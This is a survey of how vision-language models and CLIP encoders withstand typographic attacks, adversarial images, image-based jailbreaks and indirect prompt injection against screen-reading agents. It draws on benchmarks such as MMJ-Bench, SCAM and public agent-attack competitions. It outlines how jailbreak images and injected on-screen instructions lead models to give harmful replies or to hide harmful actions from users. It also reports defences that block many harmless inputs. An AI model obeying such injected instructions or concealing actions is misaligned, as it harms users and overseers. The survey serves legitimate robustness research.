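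The attacker only has to choose a word and write it on a note, with no need for weights, gradients, surrogate models or queries. A perturbation budget doesn't apply, because the pixels under the note can change completely. In practice, the attacker is limited by what bystanders would notice or find odd.

Training against tiny perturbations doesn't stop an encoder from responding to writing in an image. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) studied adversarially trained CLIP and LLaVA models. When the researchers tried to make their most robust models output a chosen sentence, using a perturbation budget of 16/255, parts of that sentence appeared as visible text in the altered images. Because the training had blocked subtler changes, writing the words was apparently one of the most effective attacks left.

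### Four test sets and three tasks

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, which Jia Chengyu and four colleagues released in April 2026, tests whether robust encoders also handle such pictures well. The audit covers 22 models: four ordinary CLIP encoders, six adversarially fine-tuned ones (four FARE and two TeCoA), four versions of Google's newer SigLIP 2 encoder, and eight full vision-language models from the BLIP-2 and PaliGemma 2 families.

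Two of the test sets contain misleading words. RTA-100, from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), has 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories with a wrong label physically attached. The other set has ImageNet pictures with wrong class names added digitally.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. It includes only photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong while giving the right class less than 15% confidence. People recognise about 90% of them. The photographs are called adversarial because of this filtering, and no attacker is involved.

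For the last set, Jia Chengyu's team searched for prompts that make an image generator produce confusing pictures of animals, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". A genetic algorithm started with 20 prompts per animal and recombined them over eight generations. It favoured prompts whose pictures fooled a classifier but still resembled the right animal according to CLIP. The test uses 100 pictures of each of ten animals. The paper doesn't name the classifier. If it was a CLIP model, a low score for CLIP would partly reflect how the researchers chose the pictures.

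The paper shows most results as graphs and gives three accuracies in the text. Ordinary CLIP scored 38.25% on the generated animals, and robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100. These are probably averages over each model family, since a single model's score on 1,000 pictures would be a multiple of 0.1%. The paper concludes that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most natural tests, although their accuracy on ImageNet was comparable. SigLIP 2 did best overall.

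The other two tasks were segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to a named object, and question answering. SigLIP 2 was again the most robust. Added words barely affected BLIP-2's segmentation, but its segmentation was poor in general. The question-answering results are weak evidence about the encoders themselves because the encoders were paired with different language components. The CLIP encoders fed an older network that processes questions with an LSTM, a pre-transformer design, whereas the SigLIP encoder was part of PaliGemma 2, which has a modern language model.

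### Better against attacks, worse on hard photographs

*Double Visual Defense* reported similar losses on ImageNet-A in January 2025, although Jia Chengyu's team describes the weakness of robust CLIP as previously unknown. The 2025 paper's figures also allow a comparison with ordinary CLIP. The number after each name is again the training budget.

| Accuracy, % | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | Nine other clean sets, average | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
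|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 75.5 | 0* | 72.7 | 70.8 | 68.9 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5 | 17.4 | 64.1 | 40.6 | 53.4 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1 | 35.7 | 54.8 | 32.5 | 47.6 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 56.6 | 23.7 | 43.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 19.8 | 39.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 72.8 | – | 73.4 | 46.5 | 59.9 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 73.0 | 46.1 | 63.3 |

(*Measured on the version of CLIP that takes larger images.)

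All four fine-tuned encoders resist gradient attacks far better than the CLIP model they started from, but they lose at least 30 points each on ImageNet-A. Across the five encoders, the rank correlation between accuracy under attack and accuracy on ImageNet-A is −0.9. If the two accuracies were unrelated, a correlation this low would occur by chance about once in 24 times.

ΔCLIP doesn't fit this pattern. Its developers used adversarial training from the start of CLIP-style training, on about a billion web images, instead of fine-tuning a finished model on ImageNet. It has the best accuracy under attack and almost matches OpenCLIP, an ordinary encoder trained on public data, on ImageNet-A. The comparison somewhat favors ΔCLIP, because it is a larger model and takes larger images. Larger images alone raised OpenAI's CLIP from 70.8% to 77.5% on ImageNet-A. Including ΔCLIP weakens the correlation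 to −0.37. Improving robustness to small pixel changes can reduce robustness to unusual photographs, as it did in the fine-tuned encoders, but the loss doesn't have to be that large.

### Does lower clean accuracy explain the loss?

Clean ImageNet accuracy does not explain the lower accuracy on ImageNet-A, since TeCoA trained at 2/255 is 4.6 points more accurate than CLIP on clean ImageNet pictures but 38.3 points less accurate on ImageNet-A. Among the models Ren and colleagues studied, ImageNet-A scores correlated almost perfectly with general capability, so fine-tuning evidently broke a correlation that usually holds.

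But ImageNet is a poor measure of the general ability of encoders fine-tuned on it. The same TeCoA encoder's average accuracy fell from 72.7% to 54.8% on nine other sets of clean pictures, including cars, flowers and satellite images. *Double Visual Defense* suggests that the fine-tuned encoders overfitted to ImageNet. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also notes that TeCoA generalises poorly beyond its fine-tuning data. FARE, whose features stay closer to CLIP's, scores higher than TeCoA on ImageNet-A at each training budget, which fits the overfitting explanation.

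A broad loss of ability probably explains part of the drop, but how much is uncertain. FARE at 2/255 keeps 88% of CLIP's accuracy on the nine clean sets but only 57% on ImageNet-A. Hard photographs may be more sensitive to a small loss of ability. OpenAI's private training data seems to help particularly on ImageNet-A, where OpenCLIP scores 24 points lower than CLIP despite matching it on the nine clean sets. Fine-tuning may have erased some of that advantage.

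*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) distinguishes effective robustness from relative robustness. Effective robustness is accuracy on unusual pictures beyond what a model's clean accuracy would predict, while relative robustness is the gain or loss in accuracy on those pictures from a change in training. The study found that robustness training had little effect on ImageNet-A accuracy. Its classifiers already did badly on ImageNet-A, so their accuracy had much less room to fall than CLIP's.

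*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) controlled for clean accuracy in 20 adversarially trained ResNets. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, which contains common image corruptions, stayed at a roughly constant fraction of clean accuracy. On ObjectNet, which has unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, that fraction was lower for the adversarially trained models, so their lower clean accuracy could not explain the whole drop in ObjectNet accuracy.

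They argue that adversarial training makes a model rely more on spurious features, such as a background that usually accompanies an object. Their simplest case is a linear model with weights $\theta$ that predicts $Y$ from features $X$. If the attacker may change the features by a total Euclidean distance of $\epsilon$, the worst squared error is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2\big)^2$$

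A model that puts a weight of 1 on the object alone has $\lVert\theta\rVert_2=1$. If it splits the weight equally between object and background, $\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ falls to 0.71 and the attacker can do less harm. But the model then relies on the background and will fail when the background changes.

This explanation is weaker for FARE and TeCoA, whose training caps the change to each pixel separately. Under that cap, the sum of the absolute weights replaces $\lVert\theta\rVert_2$, and the sum is 1 in both cases. Relying on the background then helps only if the background varies on a larger scale than the object's features. Moayeri and colleagues found the same difference in experiments that swapped backgrounds between classes. Nine of the ten models trained with a Euclidean budget lost more accuracy than ordinary models did, compared with five of the ten trained with a per-pixel cap.

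Another possibility is that the fine-tuned encoders miss detail. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's features much less sensitive to fine variations in pixels. Reading seems to suffer especially. In *Double Visual Defense*, replacing LLaVA's encoder with TeCoA at 4/255 cut its score by 47% on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, and by 14% on general questions.

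Robust CLIP's low score on RTA-100 is difficult to interpret, because an encoder that reads badly should be harder to mislead with words. The audit reports how often a model named the right object, but not how often it named the attacker's word, so robust CLIP may have failed to recognise many of the objects regardless of what was written on them.

### Sticky notes: SCAM

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the attacker's success more directly. Nine people photographed objects next to sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, producing 1,162 pictures with 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. For each picture, the researchers made a clean version by covering the word with the note's colour, and a synthetic version by adding the word back in a computer font.

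Each model had to choose between the object and the written word. With only two options, a wrong answer is normally the one the attacker wanted, so the targeted success rate is about 100% minus the accuracy. The format may overstate the danger because it gives the model the attacker's word as a possible answer.

| Accuracy, % | Word covered | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336, encoder of the LLaVA models below | 99.2 | 33.9 |
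| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

The clean scores are almost identical and cannot be used to predict which models the notes will mislead. Across 99 encoders tested on their own, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points and synthetic words by 36.

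Ten encoders with the same architecture scored between 68% and 92% on the images with handwritten words, depending on their training data. Encoder size made no noticeable difference. Some weakly trained encoders lost no accuracy when the words were visible. One scored 88.1% with the words covered and 89.8% with them visible, probably because it could not read them.

Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the failures of the smaller LLaVA and Gemma models to weak image encoders, but Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder, and comparable SigLIP encoders scored about 85% on their own. They also trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with an encoder that scored 74.8% on the handwritten words, compared with 33.9% for the original encoder. This version scored 45.5%, compared with 54.7% for the original LLaVA-1.5. It also scored 7.5 points lower with the words covered, and the researchers didn't tune the training for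 the new encoder, so the stronger encoder might help in a fairer test.

They conclude that a larger language model helps. The largest LLaVA and Gemma models do resist much better than the smaller ones, but resistance doesn't rise steadily with size, and Gemma 3 got worse between 4 and 12 billion parameters. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA also uses a different family of language model from the smaller versions, so size may not be the only cause. Telling the models not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference.

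### Text attacks on models from 2026

Newer models can still be misled by text in other settings, despite GPT-4o's good result with sticky notes. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) put misleading text on screen in videos and counted how often a model gave the attacker's chosen answer. On WorldSense, a set of questions about videos with sound, this happened 56.7% of the time with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 49.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.1 Pro was most vulnerable to misleading text in the prompt, which succeeded 46.6% of the time.

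Models and people can also read different text in the same picture. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 pictures with thinly outlined text on top of different, softly shaded text. Ten people read both texts correctly in 96% of the pictures. Six current GPT, Gemini and Claude models usually read the outlined text but got the shaded text right at most 1% of the time, even when the prompt explained where to look. When the researchers shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded text 94 to 100% of the time. Two systems that resize the same picture differently could therefore read different words in it.

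## Images that make a model break its rules: MMJ-Bench

A jailbreak succeeds only if the model produces content that it should refuse, such as threats or help with a crime. If an altered image makes a model write nonsense, the model does worse on a test of accuracy under perturbation, but the jailbreak still fails. A model can therefore do well on a jailbreak test either because it refuses harmful requests or because it doesn't understand them.

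Jailbreaks resemble targeted attacks more than untargeted ones because the attacker wants an answer to a particular request, although many different replies would satisfy the attacker.

### Six attacks in one pipeline

*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks and defences that earlier papers had tested on different data and with different rules for success. It starts with 200 harmful text requests from HarmBench, a standard test set for language models. Each attack turns the requests into pairs of images and prompts, which a model answers with or without a defence. GPT-4 and a classifier from HarmBench separately judge whether each reply is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get a harmful reply.

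Three of the six attacks put harmful written words or generated illustrations in the image and keep the accompanying prompt harmless. These are FigStep, HADES and the method behind MM-SafetyBench, which also exists as a fixed set of 1,680 harmful requests. HADES also adds an optimised perturbation. The other three, VisualAdv, ImgJP and AttackVLM, optimise pixels to make harmful replies more likely. VisualAdv and ImgJP prepare their images on surrogate models, while AttackVLM repeatedly queries the model under attack.

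The table gives results for five of the attacks, judged first by GPT-4 and then by the classifier. With 200 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

| Attack success, %, GPT-4 / classifier | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | HADES | ImgJP | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84 / 50.5 | 45.5 / 27 | 64.5 / 42.5 | 61.5 / 57 | 64.5 / 62.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 45 / 26.5 | 45 / 34.5 | 56.5 / 32.5 | 35 / 30.5 | 33.5 / 25 |
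| Qwen-VL | 85.5 / 42 | 51 / 27 | 30 / 11 | 8 / 11 | 7 / 7.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 54 / 14 | 41 / 10.5 | 64 / 17 | 44 / 43 | 34.5 / 27 |
| MiniGPT-4, 7B | 19.5 / 6 | 20.5 / 12.5 | 53.5 / 22 | 62.5 / 51 | 50 / 44 |
| MiniGPT-4, 13B | 22 / 11.5 | 31.5 / 21.5 | 56 / 33.5 | 65.5 / 60 | 64 / 62.5 |

### The order changes with the kind of attack

With GPT-4 as the judge, Qwen-VL is the easiest of the six models to jailbreak with FigStep and by far the hardest with ImgJP. The MiniGPT-4 models show the opposite pattern. Rank correlations calculated from the published rates are high between attacks of the same kind and negative between attacks of different kinds.

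| Rank correlation across six models | GPT-4 | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep and MM-SafetyBench | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| ImgJP and AttackVLM | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| FigStep and ImgJP | −0.71 | −0.31 |
| FigStep and AttackVLM | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| MM-SafetyBench and AttackVLM | −0.37 | −0.28 |

Six models are too few to establish that the two kinds of resistance are negatively related, since two unrelated tests would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.71 about one time in seven. The ImgJP comparison is also uneven because its surrogates included both MiniGPT-4 models, so those two were attacked directly while the others faced a transferred attack. AttackVLM is a fairer comparison because it was fitted to each model separately. Its correlations with FigStep and MM-SafetyBench are weaker but still give no sign that resistance to one kind of attack predicts resistance to the other.

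Qwen-VL has the lowest average attack success rate, 26% as judged by GPT-4. But five of the eight attack settings in that average are versions of the optimised attacks that Qwen-VL resists well. On the other three alone (FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and HADES), it would rank fifth of six models in resistance.

Weng and colleagues suggest that models which understand pictures better are more vulnerable to harmful content they can read. They measured the models' usefulness with MM-Vet, a set of ordinary tasks such as recognising objects and reading text. The scores support their suggestion, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with FigStep's success rate under either judge. The weaker models often resisted by accident. For example, InstructBLIP repeated the words in the picture, and MiniGPT-4 apologised that it could not generate images.

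### When is a reply harmful?

GPT-4 put FigStep's average success rate at 52%, while the classifier put it at 25%. For ImgJP the two were much closer, at 46% and 42%. Weng and colleagues say the judges probably differ because models often describe the harmful content in a picture without answering the request, which GPT-4 counts as harmful and the classifier may not. The strongest attack on average is HADES according to GPT-4 but ImgJP according to the classifier.

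A high success rate also doesn't show that the attack caused the harmful replies. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, first measured how often models complied without an attack. LLaVA-1.6 complied with 80% of 315 harmful requests from SafeBench, and FigStep reduced this to 48%. MMJ-Bench's results have no such baseline, so its high rates for some models are hard to interpret.

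### Defences and harmless requests

A model could get a perfect jailbreak score by refusing everything, so Weng and colleagues ran MM-Vet again with each of four defences switched on to check whether the model was still useful. JailGuard alters the input several times and looks for inconsistent replies. CIDER cleans the image and checks whether the image's relation to the text changes. VLGuard fine-tunes the model on safety examples, and AdaShield adds a protective instruction to the prompt.

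| MM-Vet score, from 0 to 1 | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen-VL | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4, 7B | MiniGPT-4, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| JailGuard | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| CIDER | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| VLGuard | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.50 | – | 0.20 | – |
| AdaShield | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

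JailGuard and CIDER refuse any input they flag, and the drops in score suggest that they flagged many harmless inputs. With JailGuard, the smaller MiniGPT-4 lost more than four fifths of its score. AdaShield halved the score of LLaVA-1.5, although Weng and colleagues conclude that it had little or no negative effect on usefulness.

VLGuard did best overall of the four defences. According to the classifier, it reduced the success of every attack on both LLaVA models to zero while leaving their MM-Vet scores intact. But on Qwen-VL, it lowered FigStep's success only from 42% to 33%. The pipeline prepares its attacks before it applies a defence, so an adaptive attacker might do considerably better against all four.

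### Newer models and stricter judging

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) assembles 13 attacks and 15 defences and replaces the yes-or-no verdict with three scores. It rates a reply's harmfulness from 1 to 10, and its fit to the request and level of detail from 1 to 5 each. An attack succeeds only if the reply gets at least 3 on each scale, so a vague reply doesn't count. This removes some false alarms, but a reply can also lack detail because the model is weak.

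The main results cover ten models and eight attacks that need no access to a model's weights. The table compares FigStep with MML, an attack that disguises the request so that the model has to decode it.

| Attack success, % | FigStep | MML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.2 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 13.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8 | 50.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash | 24.3 | 28.3 |
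| Gemma 3 27B | 28.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.9 | 34.6 |
| Kimi-VL | 39.9 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 44.5 | 0.3 |
| GLM-4.1V | 51.3 | 22.7 |

The rank correlation is −0.15, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.71 to 0.53. MML almost never succeeds against DeepSeek-VL2, probably because the model can't decode the request. Its replies to MML averaged only 1.2 out of 5 for how well they fit the request.

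MML is unusual, though. FigStep's results have rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.58 with those of three other attacks, CS-DJ, HIMRD and JOOD, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are among the four most resistant models under all five attacks. With only ten models, these estimates are also uncertain, but they fit the idea that thorough safety training helps against several kinds of jailbreak. They don't show whether it also helps against perturbations optimised with gradients, because the benchmark tested those on only one old model, MiniGPT-4.

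### Images that work on one model only

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether jailbreak images optimised on some models also work on others, using more than 40 open models. An image optimised on one model always jailbroke that model, usually for many different requests, but had little or no effect on any other. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but still failed on the rest. Images transferred no better to models that shared an image encoder or a language model with the one attacked.

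Schaeffer and colleagues got partial transfer only between near-identical models. In one test, they optimised an image on a source model and tried it on three models that had the same starting weights but more training data. It raised their harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with about 87% on the source. Optimising on eight close relatives of a target worked much better, though one model, trained in two stages instead of one, still resisted. Schaeffer and colleagues tried hard to make jailbreaks transfer and mostly failed, but they did not claim it was impossible.

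Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Every model receives text in the same form, but each has a connecting layer that converts images into features specific to that model, so an attack on one model's features may not work on another. In their simplest case, two models compute the same function, $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, but the second model's features are a rotated version of the first's. Adding $\delta$ to the features changes the first model's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$, where $Q$ is the rotation. If $Q$ is random and $\delta$ is the most harmful change for the first model, the ratio of the second effect to the first averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$ for $H$ features. With 4,096 features, the standard deviation is 1.6%.

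Real models differ by more than a rotation, but the experimental results fit the same pattern. Optimised text jailbreaks transferred between models, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Changes to the image's features after the connecting layer also transferred, although an ordinary user can submit only the image. Attacks that change a commercial model's description of a photograph transfer far better than the image jailbreaks did. This may be because they only need to change how the encoder represents the image and don't have to overcome the language model's training to refuse.

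Transfer between models has since improved. Cui and colleagues prepared a single image on Qwen2-VL and tested it on five other open models with AdvBench, a set of harmful text requests. It succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 6% with no attack. Part of the gain came from the accompanying prompt. On four of the five models, the prompt alone succeeded about a quarter of the time, compared with 58% for the full attack. On three small commercial models, with the most harmful requests removed, the attack raised the success rate from 20% to 32%.

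Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbreak Connectivity* that their optimised images beat FigStep's by 25 points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Benchmarks that reuse stored images

Stored jailbreak images can go out of date, just as stored images for targeted attacks do. UMK, an older attack that combines an optimised image with optimised text, succeeded on 70% of AdvBench requests against the model Cui and colleagues prepared it on. On the five other models, its success rate averaged 5%, which is slightly lower than the rate with no attack and far below the newer image's 52%.

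Images with readable words or harmful illustrations don't depend on one model's internal features, so their effectiveness changes differently over time. They may even become more effective as models get better at reading, unless safety training keeps up. JailBreakV-28K, a widely used fixed set, consists mostly of text attacks. The survey *JailbreakZoo* (2024) lists 20,000 text-based items in it and 8,000 image-based ones, so an overall success rate on the set mainly reflects resistance to text attacks.

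Cui and colleagues' SafeBench results include FigStep, which uses a fixed set of readable images, and three attacks that use optimised images. Across the five models not used to prepare the attacks, FigStep's success rates have rank correlations of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4 with those of the optimised attacks. FigStep's success rates therefore did not usefully predict those of the optimised attacks here, though five models are too few for a firm conclusion.

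### Instructions on a screen

Some models now act as agents that operate a computer, using screenshots to control the mouse and keyboard. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page or advertisement, and the agent may follow them instead of the user's. The attack resembles a misleading sticky note, except that the attacker wants a specific action instead of a wrong description.

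*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. More capable models, as measured by graduate-level science questions (GPQA), were slightly harder to attack overall. But models of similar capability, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, differed greatly in robustness.

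The competition provides little evidence about images. The main text does not give the share of attacks that used images, and its examples are text.

A successor competition did include screens. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, eight of which used screenshots. Attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time on agents that used screens, compared with 4.8% on agents that called software tools and 2.5% on coding agents. Rates varied widely by model. Attacks on screens succeeded 16.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly twice its rate with tools, and 1.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. Across all settings, the correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31, which is not statistically significant with so few models.

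These rates are easier to trust than those of most jailbreak tests because, in nearly all scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final reply, which lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts overall, but only about half of those also met the other conditions, so its final rate was 8.5%.

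Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 stored successful attacks against all the models. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most resistant, failing 2.5% of the time. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest model in the live competition, failed less often on the stored attacks (45%) than Qwen3-VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Attacks that had worked on Qwen3-VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models. A stored set filled with attacks that had worked on weak models would therefore make strong models look almost invulnerable.

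The organisers planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios to keep the test current. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they had held six rounds by August 2026, and the scenarios still included computer use.

### One success in many attempts

An average success rate can make a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. At a rate of 0.5%, a hundred independent attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one success.

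Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others and attackers learn from failures. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had an average success rate of 0.5% over about 12,000 attempts, but attackers eventually succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition. In the 2025 competition's follow-up test, which used attacks already known to work on some model, a single attempt succeeded in 20 to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attempts, attacks had succeeded against most models in nearly all scenarios. The average rate helps estimate how often an automated attack on many users would work, but the share of scenarios with any success matters more for a valuable target that someone will attack repeatedly.

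### What developers report

Developers' own summaries mostly describe jailbreaks and prompt injection without separating image attacks from text attacks. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that runs the competitions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved those replies, so test results for the bare model can differ from those for the product.

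OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The difficult requests in that comparison came from real use and from people trying to break the model. OpenAI cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

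## When one robustness score predicts another

A robustness score can predict the result of another test almost perfectly or not at all, and much of the difference comes from how similar the two tests are. The table compares pairs of tests from seven benchmarks and attack studies. Its last three columns show whether the attackers in the two tests have the same knowledge of the model, perturbation budget and goal. A dash means that at least one of the tests has no attacker.

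| Study | Predicting test | Predicted test | Models | Rank correlation | Same knowledge | Same budget | Same goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders in LLaVA | APGD | ensemble attack | 8 | 1.00 | yes | yes | yes |
| Transfer attacks | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA | 11 | 0.97 | yes | yes | yes |
| MMJ-Bench | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | 6 | 0.94 | yes | yes | yes |
| Transfer attacks | MPCAttack, any wrong description | MPCAttack, chosen description | 8 | 0.71 and 0.83 | yes | yes | no |
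| Encoders in LLaVA | ensemble attack | exact chosen sentence | 4 | 0.80 | yes | yes | no |
| Transfer attacks | AdvDiffVLM | IAU-FOA | 6 | 0.14 | yes | no | yes |
| MMJ-Bench | FigStep | AttackVLM | 6 | −0.31 | no | no | yes |
| REVAL | clean pictures | stored attack images | 25 | 0.63 | – | – | – |
| B-AVIBench | ordinary damage | query attack | 14 | 0.00 | – | – | – |
| VLM-RobustBench, MMMU-Pro | damage, scored by mRCE | same answers, scored by mCE | 9 | −0.18 | – | – | – |
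| Encoders in LLaVA | ensemble attack | ordinary damage | 5 | −0.20 | – | – | – |
| Robust CLIP encoders | gradient attack | hard natural photographs | 5 | −0.90 | – | – | – |

The three pairs with fully matching attackers have the highest correlations, but matching does not guarantee a high correlation. FOA and IAU-FOA also match on all three points, and their correlation across six commercial models is only 0.54. The MMJ-Bench correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.64 with the other judge. Matched tests also tend to share pictures, surrogate models and scoring rules, which raises the correlation for reasons that have little to do with the attacker.

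Robustness to one attack does not necessarily predict robustness to another with the same goal. FigStep and AttackVLM both try to get a harmful reply, FigStep with readable words and AttackVLM with optimised pixels, but success with one does not usefully predict success with the other. *FusionAudit* found a similar contrast on 18 models, with a correlation of 0.68 between two pixel attacks and 0.01 between a pixel attack and overlaid words.

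### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The results for ordinary damage and attacks look unrelated in B-AVIBench, but *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical reason to expect some connection, derived for Gaussian noise.

Take a picture that a classifier gets right and add independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a flat boundary at distance $d$ from the picture divides right answers from wrong ones. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, however many pixels the picture has. The model errs when this part exceeds $d$, so the error rate $p$ is

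$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d=-s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The total length of the noise does depend on the number of colour values, $n$, and is about $s\sqrt{n}$.

A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so with $s=0.1$ the noise has a length of about 38.8. If the model errs on 1% of noisy copies, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.33$ and the nearest error is 0.23 away, about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Reducing the error rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, increases the distance to the nearest error to only 0.37.

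By comparison, an attacker who may change every value by 8/255 can move the picture a distance of 12.2. If the model is about equally sensitive to all the values, a flat boundary would be out of that attacker's reach only if the error rate in noise were below $10^{-3200}$. No benchmark could measure such a rate. A test with a thousand noisy pictures can't even reliably distinguish 0.01% from zero.

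For a single picture and a flat boundary, the fewer errors a model makes in noise, the farther away its nearest error is. Models therefore rank in the same order on both tests, even if an attacker defeats all of them. This may not hold when scores are averaged over many pictures. Suppose model A errs on 1% of the noisy copies of every picture, while model B errs on every copy of 1% of the pictures and on fewer than one copy in a billion of the others. Both score 99% in noise. An attacker who can move a picture by 0.3 in any direction defeats A on every picture but B on only 1%, because B's nearest error on each of the other pictures is at least 0.6 away.

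Ford and colleagues checked the formula on classifiers for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each picture, they found the noise strength that produced a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained model deviated the most, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicted from its results in noise.

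### Where the formula stops working

Real boundaries can curve. If the images a model gets wrong formed a shell around a picture, the model could err on 1% of noisy copies even though the nearest error was about 39 away, not the 0.23 that a flat boundary implies. If they instead formed a thin spike reaching almost to the original picture, random noise would rarely land in it.

A related result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for an error region of any shape. If the model is wrong on a share $p < 1/2$ of the noisy copies, then at least half of the copies lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an error. This bound applies to the copies, and the original may be closer to an error or farther from one. Ford and colleagues also report an exception to the usual pattern, in which adversarial training made a classifier of handwritten digits more robust to small perturbations but did not improve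 its results in noise.

The formula doesn't cover other kinds of damage. Fog and reduced contrast change a picture in systematic directions, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was only 55% accurate on the strongest contrast reduction, compared with 86% for the ordinary model. Saving the pictures as JPEGs can also affect accuracy. One ImageNet classifier was right on 57% of pictures with strong noise when the researchers added the noise in memory, but on only 10% of the benchmark's published JPEG versions.

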